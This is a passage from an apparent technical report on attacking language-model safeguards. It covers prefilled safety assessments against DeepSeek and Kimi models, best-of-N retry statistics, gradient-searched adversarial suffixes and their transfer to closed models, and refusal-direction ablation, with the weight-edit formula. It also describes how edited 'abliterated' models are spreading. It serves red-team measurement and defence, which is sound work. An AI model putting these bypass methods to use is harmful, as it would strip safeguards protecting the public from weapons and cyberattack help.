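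A tailored opening avoided most of that loss. Struppek and colleagues looked at how gpt-oss-120b reasons about borderline requests outside the test set, then wrote an opening in the same style that rated the request as safe. The model continued as though it had produced that rating itself. The opening succeeded on 92.2 percent of requests, and the answers were more than 50 percent longer than those from the generic strategies. The mathematics score fell by only 4.8 points.

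On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the same approach succeeded 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the best generic strategy. The rate rose to 83.8 percent when the team also ended the reasoning early. In these models, the decision to refuse seems to have moved from the first words of the answer to an assessment inside the reasoning. This makes generic attacks less effective, but anyone who can edit the reasoning can also write that assessment.

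### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI has since tested two stronger open-weight models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes the May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which every attack ran through DeepSeek's official API rather than on local weights. The model answered no direct requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three attacks then bypassed its safeguards almost every time.

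| Attack | Success rate | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | User's message | About 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | User's message and system prompt | About 45 minutes |
| Prefilled safety assessment | 99.6% | User's message, system prompt and start of the response | About 150 minutes |

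Prefilling took the most time and control, but it did no better than a prompt anyone could copy from social media. The test therefore shows that V4-Pro's safeguards are weak in general, and gives little evidence of what prefilling adds. The test went through DeepSeek's API, where a filter might have helped block the direct requests. The successful attacks still got past whatever protection was in place, and someone running the weights would face no more than that.

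The effect of prefilling is clearer in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a prefill, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent. They used the same short prefill for every request, so an attacker who had it would not need to adapt it.

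The headline figures don't show whether FAR.AI ran this test through an API or on local weights. Both were plausible, since *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, and FAR.AI's results came out on November 9. The difference matters because Moonshot has filtered its own service before, and a prefill that worked on that service might have defeated a filter as well as the refusal training.

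Prefilling can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. A prefill could make the model willing to help with an attack without making it more skilled at doing so, and the 99.4 percent figure alone doesn't measure the quality of that help.

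### APIs that accept prefills

As the DeepSeek test suggests, some hosted APIs also allow prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documentation describes a trial feature that forces an answer to begin with the customer's text, and a field for supplying reasoning in the same way. Huawei Cloud, SiliconFlow (which also hosts open-weight models) and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describe similar options, and LiteLLM lists Mistral among the providers that support them. Customers mostly want prefilling for ordinary reasons, such as making the model finish a piece of code or reply in a fixed format.

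Some closed models have allowed prefilling too. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it for skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic later withdrew it from newer models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) notes that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, and Anthropic's API returns an error if a customer tries it on a model without support. According to Do, who works at the security firm Trend Micro, an OpenAI engineer told a developer who asked for prefilling that the company had no plans to allow it.

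A red-teamer should therefore record whether an API accepts prefills in the answer and whether it also accepts them in the reasoning. A provider that accepts prefills can still apply its filters and account rules to them.

Blocking prefills doesn't remove the weakness, because a prompt may lead the model to produce the same opening by itself. Some attacks search for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model as likely as possible to start its reply with an agreeable phrase. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, this worked on 36.5 percent of harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 42.1 percent for a five-token prefill. The standard version of this search uses calculations on the model's weights, so it is also easier for someone who has downloaded them.

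## What unlimited private attempts do to a success rate

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular request gets a harmful, useful answer. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

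P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.3 percent chance of success, an attacker whose account is banned after 20 attempts has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts on a private machine, that chance rises to 95 percent, although the model is just as likely to refuse each time.

When refusals are less consistent, a few attempts are enough to get past them. This was the case when UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which at first refused some hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). Even if a model refuses a task 70 percent of the time, five tries will include at least one without a refusal 83 percent of the time.

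### When some requests are harder than others

The formula applies to one request at a time, but red-teamers usually report an average over many requests. If half the requests in a test have p = 0.6 percent and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.3 percent. After 1,000 attempts at each request, almost all of the first half and none of the second have succeeded, so the success rate levels off near 50 percent.

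In practice, p is likely to vary more smoothly, with many requests close to zero. A common way to model this is the beta distribution, in which the density of requests at each value of p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The numbers α and β set its shape. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over this distribution gives the share of requests that are still unbroken after n attempts:

unbroken share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + n)] ≈ C × n^(−α)

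Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is a constant. For large n, the approximation on the right is a power law. It arises because almost all requests with p well above 1/n have succeeded at least once after n attempts, so most of the remaining requests have p below about 1/n. In a beta distribution, the share of requests with p that low is proportional to n^(−α).

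The table compares three sets of requests with the same average p of 0.3 percent. The last column uses α = 0.5 and β ≈ 166.

| Attempts at each request | Every request at 0.3% | Half at 0.6%, half at 0 | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 87% |

A test that stopped at 20 attempts could hardly tell these cases apart, yet by 1,000 they differ by up to 45 points.

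Defences can differ in the same way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemma-2-9B. A defence called SAGE, which tells the model to judge each request before answering, stopped 99.8 percent of individual attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6 percent. But SAGE failed at least once on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The classifier's failures must have been concentrated on a few requests, because a 4.4 percent chance of failure on every attempt would have broken about 99 of the 100. With SAGE, the model's verdict also varies between runs, so every retry gives the attacker a new chance of a wrong verdict.

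### Measured curves

In 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, with small random changes to the text each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once without changes. The success rate was 41 percent after 100 altered attempts and 78 percent after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89 percent. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the shape of the curves is still useful. For most models they fitted this equation well:

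−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 100 percent, the left side nearly equals the unbroken share, so the equation becomes the same kind of power law as before, with b in place of α. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the team predicted the success rate on text requests at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

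This result was puzzling because the formula for a single request makes failure fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that each request did follow the exponential curve. The power law came from averaging over requests, a few of which had extremely small p. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its success rate rose faster than a power law. Every request to it succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

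Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the beta distribution for forecasting in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points. Using each request's observed success frequency directly in the formula gave an error of 12 points, because this assigns no chance of success to a request that failed all 100 attempts. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack generator on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth and were 17 points ahead at 1,000.

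*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports that the power law is only an approximation. In 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A fixed exponent fitted to the early attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken as attempts increase. Biroli's own method, fitted to 100 variations of each request, predicted the share still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the beta method. Most of these experiments varied the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which only someone with the weights can do.

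A company that serves millions of people has a related problem, because its users send many different requests and one bad answer may be enough to cause harm. If request i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this risk by taking the ten test queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolating how the extremes grow with more queries. In tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured risk 86 percent of the time. Even with that wide a margin, a forecast can warn of failures that 900 ordinary tests would miss.

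For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer from its token probabilities instead of sampling answers and counting how often it appeared. Anyone with the weights can do the same, so they can detect a one-in-a-million answer without a million attempts. An API customer can do this only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

All of these curves assume that the attempts differ. On GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 56 percent of requests using 500 attempts with random changes, 22 times the rate they got by repeating the original text. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early experiments had used a fixed prompt at temperature 0, so its 100 attempts were one attempt repeated. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, which would reveal this error.

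### What limits attempts through an API

Price is the most obvious limit. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so if an attempt costs c, the expected cost is c/p. At p = 0.3 percent and one cent per attempt, that is about $3.33. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts on GPT-4o at $9, and that many attempts were enough to succeed on half the requests. FAR.AI's higher prices, starting at about $58, are for a jailbreak that works across most requests in a domain.

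Price deters almost nobody from asking short questions like these, but it matters more when each attempt is a long task. In UK AISI's simulated company network, one full-length hacking run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could buy about 700 V4-Pro runs for the price of ten Opus runs. But V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, and extra runs don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

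Rate limits mostly slow the attacker down. At 100 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days, which gives the provider time to notice the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic judges, left out proprietary models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Bans are less effective when it is easy to open another account. An attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts if each account lasts for 20.

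The provider can also lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while the attempts are under way. Suppose it notices a pattern after 200 attempts and changes its filter, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.03 percent. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 57 percent, compared with 95 percent on a downloaded copy, where p stays at 0.3 percent.

### What limits attempts on a private machine

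A local attacker's first limit is hardware. If a machine produces 1,000 tokens a second across several parallel runs and each answer is 500 tokens long, it can make 10,000 attempts in under an hour and a half, at the cost of electricity and wear. A very large model may need a rented cluster, which makes each attempt cost more, but the attacker still has no API account that could be banned.

An attacker who makes thousands of attempts needs an automatic judge to find the useful answers. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of failed attempts as successes, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. At f = 1 percent, the chance is 98 percent after 400 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. If the real success rate per attempt is p = 0.3 percent, 1,000 attempts produce about 3 real successes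 and 10 false ones, which someone has to tell apart.

Judges can be much worse than that. Biroli had people check a sample of flagged answers without knowing which judge had flagged them. Of the answers one judge flagged, 14 percent were harmful, compared with 79 percent for the other judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, random variation appeared to be the most successful attack on one small model, but it had the lowest success rate once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Success rates measured over many attempts are therefore unreliable unless people have checked the answers counted as successes, as Hughes and colleagues did.

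A model that complies with a request may still give a wrong answer. Someone who wants a working exploit can test it by running the code. Chemistry instructions are harder to check, and a novice may not be able to tell a correct set from a plausible but useless one. Unlimited attempts are therefore most useful to an attacker when answers are quick and cheap to test.

### Using gradients to search

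Someone with the weights can try repeatedly and can also use gradients to make each attempt more likely to succeed. A gradient shows how much a calculated quantity would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to adjust the prompt.

The best-known example is the search for an added string that makes an agreeable opening likely, which comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The search tries to minimise:

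−log P(agreeable opening | request + string; θ)

Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements might work. The program tries a sample of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. An ordinary API returns text, not gradients, so its customers can't run this search directly.

A single string optimised on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on 84 percent of 100 new requests, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier method. If a search like this raised the chance of success per attempt from 0.3 to 30 percent, nine attempts would give about the same chance of at least one success as 1,000 did before.

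Attackers can also succeed more often by combining prompt search with repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sampling 50 answers instead of one raised the success rate of Zou and colleagues' method from 32 to 65 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25 to 73 percent on Gemma 3 1B.

### How far local attacks transfer to closed models

An attacker without access to a closed model's weights can develop an attack on a local model and then try it through the API. Zou and colleagues did this with the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, and counted a success if any of several attack strings worked. They suggest the attack did well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

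In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and tried them on other models. Success rates on the open models they highlight ranged from 41 to 61 percent. The table shows both teams' results on closed models.

| Closed model | Local models used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 66.0% |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 46.9% |
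| Claude 2 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-14B | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 20.8% |

The two teams used different requests and judges, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. Wu and colleagues list provider filters, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the lower rates on closed models, but they didn't test these separately. Their starting prompts were already jailbreaks, and on Llama-3.1-8B these succeeded 21.4 percent of the time without any optimisation, compared with 41.2 percent for the transferred attacks. Gradient optimisation may therefore explain only part of the success on closed models too. All the target models are at least a generation old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

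*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models and found that attacks were more likely to transfer when the two models had similar internal representations and when the attack was strong on the original model. But *Snare* (2026) reports that strings optimised with gradients on a base model transferred poorly to a version of the same model adapted with LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adds a small set of new weights.

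Strings can also transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, optimised 10,000 strings on each of four open models. Strings from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. Zou and colleagues found that more optimisation improved transfer at first, then reduced it as the string became too specialised to the local models.

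The API's limits on attempts are less effective when attacks transfer from the local model. The attacker can search mostly in private, where failures have few consequences and nobody sees them, and send only the best candidates to the provider. If a prepared attack has a 20 percent chance per attempt on a given request, the 20 attempts before a ban give the attacker a 99 percent chance of success.

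### Reporting success at stated budgets

A red-team report should give the success rate at several attempt budgets: one attempt, the number an API attacker could plausibly make before the provider acts, and at least 1,000 for a model that people can download. This doesn't require a separate experiment for each budget. If a tester makes M attempts at a request and k succeed, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes a success is:

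1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over all requests gives the success rate at any budget up to M. The report should also include k for each request, since an average can't show whether a few requests account for most of the successes. Readers also need to know what changed between attempts, whether the attacker used gradients, and who checked the answers the judge flagged.

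When a request has never succeeded, testers should report an upper bound on its per-attempt success probability, p, rather than zero. After m failed attempts, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/m. A request that has failed 1,000 times could still have p = 0.3 percent, in which case another 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

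## Removing refusals by editing the model's internals

Prompts, prefills and repeated attempts don't change the model itself, but someone who has the weights can also alter the computation that produces a refusal. The best-known method is refusal ablation, or abliteration, which involves finding a pattern in the model's activations that is associated with refusing, then erasing it. This requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

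### Activations and the residual stream

The weights stay the same between requests. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular piece of text, so they differ for every request and token. At each token position, the model keeps a running list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream.

The network passes this list through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. If x is the list at one position, a layer does two things in turn:

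x̃ = x + Attention(x and the lists at earlier positions)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

In each layer, the attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, works on one position at a time. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. Layers add to this list instead of replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for each possible next token.

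Just as two numbers mark a point on a flat map, a list of thousands of numbers marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think models represent concepts such as sentiment or truth as directions in this space. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation lies along its direction.

### Finding and erasing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind for refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

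r = (average x on harmful requests) − (average x on harmless requests)

If the averages were (4, 5) and (1, 1), r would be (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by 5 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate for r. For each model, the team picked the candidate whose removal best stopped refusals. That candidate also had to cause refusals when added, and removing it had to leave responses to harmless requests almost unchanged. The team excluded candidates from the last layers because removing one of those might only stop the model from writing words such as "I'm sorry".

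To remove the direction, they measured how far each activation extends along r̂ and subtracted that amount:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

The dot product r̂ · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For x = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂ because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. The part of x at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. The team did this subtraction at every layer and token position, so no layer could pass a component in the refusal direction to the next.

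This version needs software that intervenes while the model runs, but the owner can get the same effect by editing the weights once. Each matrix W that writes to the stream turns some intermediate result t into an addition Wt. The edited matrix is:

W' = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

r̂ᵀ is r̂ written as a row, so r̂ᵀW contains the dot product of r̂ with each column of W. The subtraction removes the r̂ component from every output of the matrix. If no part of the model writes along r̂, the stream never has a component in that direction.

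The two-dimensional example shows why the methods agree. Suppose a layer adds (3, −1) to x = (2, 1), which makes (5, 0). Erasing r̂ from the total gives (3.2, −2.4). Erasing it from each part first turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and (3, −1) into (2.4, −1.8), which also add up to (3.2, −2.4). Editing the weights does the second calculation in advance. The owner can save and share the edited file, and anyone who downloads it can run it with ordinary software.

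When the list has only two dimensions, erasing one direction removes half of what it can represent. A real model's lists have thousands of dimensions, so erasing one can leave most of its other abilities intact.

### Results on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, on subjects such as malware, fraud and physical harm. The original models refused nearly all of them. After the researchers erased the direction, the models refused far less often and produced unsafe answers.

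The team also ran the reverse test, adding r to the activations on 100 harmless requests that the models would normally answer, and the models refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The first test indicates that these models need the direction to refuse, and this one indicates that adding it is enough to make them refuse.

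A model that stops refusing doesn't always produce harmful content. When the researchers asked an edited Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. An edited Gemma 7B responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a harmless household mixture. An edited Qwen 72B did the opposite, opening with a refusal and then outlining the requested plan. The researchers therefore scored stock refusal phrases and harmful content separately.

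They also ran six of the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Original, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
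| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited Llama 2 70B looks almost as safe as the original when it runs with its safety-focused system prompt, but it gives harmful answers to most of the requests without it. The prompt's wording doesn't fully explain this difference, because the edited Qwen models still had attack success rates above 75 percent with Llama's prompt. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely. Since anyone running a model locally can delete the prompt, the last column better indicates the risk of releasing the weights.

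The edit had little effect on most general benchmarks. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1 percent on average. The largest loss was in Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1 to 41.8. All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where the original models' caution may have helped them answer correctly. These benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so they could miss damage that appears only in long tasks.

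Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. They say the method only marginally lowers the barrier to misuse, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

The refusal direction also helps explain how the attack strings introduced by Zou and colleagues work. When one such string was added to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, the activations' component along the refusal direction dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high. Attention heads that normally drew on the harmful instruction drew on the attack string instead. The experiment covered only one string and one small model, but it suggests that a prompt can suppress the same internal signal that ablation erases.

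### Whether the direction stands for harm or refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one direction in a model's activations can stop most refusals. The model could still store refusal in a more complicated way, and the direction might represent something else, such as danger. They left the direction's meaning open, and later work disputes both how refusal is stored and what the direction represents.

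Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models have one internal signal for harm and another for refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template markers that follow the instruction. Harmful requests tended to group together at the first position, even if the model went on to answer them, while requests at the second position grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the markers after the instruction made models refuse much less often, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those markers.

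The researchers could make a model refuse harmless requests by adding either direction. To tell the two directions apart, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request.

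The test has a weakness, because "No" is also a refusal word. A reader of the team's online summary pointed out that a model answering "No" to a question hasn't declined to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting the model to produce refusal words. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that harmfulness has its own signal than evidence of what the refusal direction means.

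A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with varying amounts of training data. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8 percent of them in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, and with over 70 percent on average in the less represented ones. They treat refusal as a threshold rule, in which the model refuses when r̂ · x, the component of its activations along the refusal direction, is large enough. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still detect harm from the activations, but this component was often too small to trigger a refusal.

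### Whether there is more than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and used gradients to adjust it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised changes to the model's normal answers to harmless requests.

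They found that refusal directions can fill a whole region, which they call a concept cone. If b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another, the cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions whose directions could control refusal. Attacks became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

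A cone alone doesn't prove that the model has several refusal mechanisms, since the cone's directions might all affect the same one. Even directions at right angles can interact. Erasing r̂ leaves a perpendicular direction unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute new activations from the altered residual stream. The team found that erasing one direction often weakened another in later layers.

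They therefore searched for directions that left each other's strength almost unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each was less effective by itself, but they worked better together. On Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more was more effective than erasing the single average-based direction, though gains beyond four were small. Erasing several average-based directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. These results are good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. But the team generated its target answers using the average-based direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that work very differently.

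In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse in the same way regardless of the reason, using 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some involved safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and professional advice. Others involved tasks the model can't do, questions with missing information, or requests that treat the model as a person. One kind was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

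The team compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs in Gemma scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. Yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The responses differed mainly in wording. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

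Erasing directions showed more of a difference. Removing a safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, according to the paper, but the models still refused 30 to 50 percent of non-safety requests, such as incomplete or unsupported ones. A separate test on a mixed pool of refusals compared a direction based on general safety requests with one based on a mixture of all 11 kinds. The table shows the share of refusals each removed.

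| Direction erased | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety refusals almost disappeared, unless the pool contained few safety refusals. The difference between the rows is still large, and suggests that the kinds of refusal share a component that a narrow sample can miss. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from several datasets, which may be one reason their single direction worked so widely.

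These findings are compatible with the original experiment, because editing one well-chosen direction can disable most refusals even if the model has several overlapping refusal mechanisms.

### When refusals remain or the model gets worse

If a model still refuses after a tester erases one direction, its refusals may still be easy to remove. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that the sample of requests may have been too narrow to capture the shared component, while Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest that another mechanism may still be working. Either way, the attack success rate after one ablation is a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve. This also applies to models with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

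The tester also needs to know why the model is still refusing. A response that the model can't open a picture, or that a question lacks essential details, isn't a safeguard, and counting it as one would overstate the model's safety. Removing such responses could also make the model less useful, because it might invent an answer instead of asking for the missing information. The system prompt can also cause refusals, as the Llama 2 results show.

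The work of Zhao and colleagues also suggests that if the model still represents a request as harmful, that representation might affect the answer by a route the edit didn't change. The model could then give a vague or evasive answer without any refusal phrase, which a count of refusal phrases would miss.

The surviving harm signal could help with defence. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that correctly classified 75 percent of requests to Qwen2 disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. A host could run such a detector as a filter alongside an open-weight model. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to a refusal.

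If an edit damages the model, the cause may be the choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues report that for many models, especially Qwen 2.5, most of the average-based directions they computed had side effects too large for a successful attack. Even the best ones did some damage. Removing the average-based direction from Qwen 2.5 14B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 67.9. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that refusals and useful abilities are inseparable, because a different direction might do less harm.

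Testers can check whether the edit damaged the model by giving the original and edited models the same harmless tasks, including long ones if the risk involves long tasks. If the edited model does worse, its score on a test of dangerous capability may also be too low.

### How widely edited models have spread

Most users don't need to edit anything, because they can download a model someone else has already edited. Stokel-Walker (2026), in the publication Transformer, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. These are counts of listings, so one edited model may appear several times in different versions. Uploaders also choose the labels themselves, and "uncensored" can include models changed by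 fine-tuning.

Automated tools have made the editing easier. According to a May 2026 alert from the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist used one to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator reports that people have used it to make more than 3,500 model variants, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. One person or automated system can download a model many times, so this figure doesn't show how many people use the variants.

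Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but an edited model doesn't necessarily have that purpose. In October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, according to Stokel-Walker. The same uploader still offers other edited models, and the site hosts similar ones from other people. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing stripped models on a mass scale was different.

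Hosted services reduce the effort further. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a startup began selling API access to edited models, including a version of GLM-5.3. Its customers don't need the hardware to run a large model or the skill to edit one. The company's site, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises the service to security testers, content-moderation teams and defence contractors. It offers logs and usage rules that customers can set, and promises not to retain data by default, which would make misuse harder to trace.

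Edited models comply with far more harmful requests than the originals typically do. Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested. These two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, while 57 percent of responses across all the models were full refusals. The testers asked each question once and used no jailbreaks.

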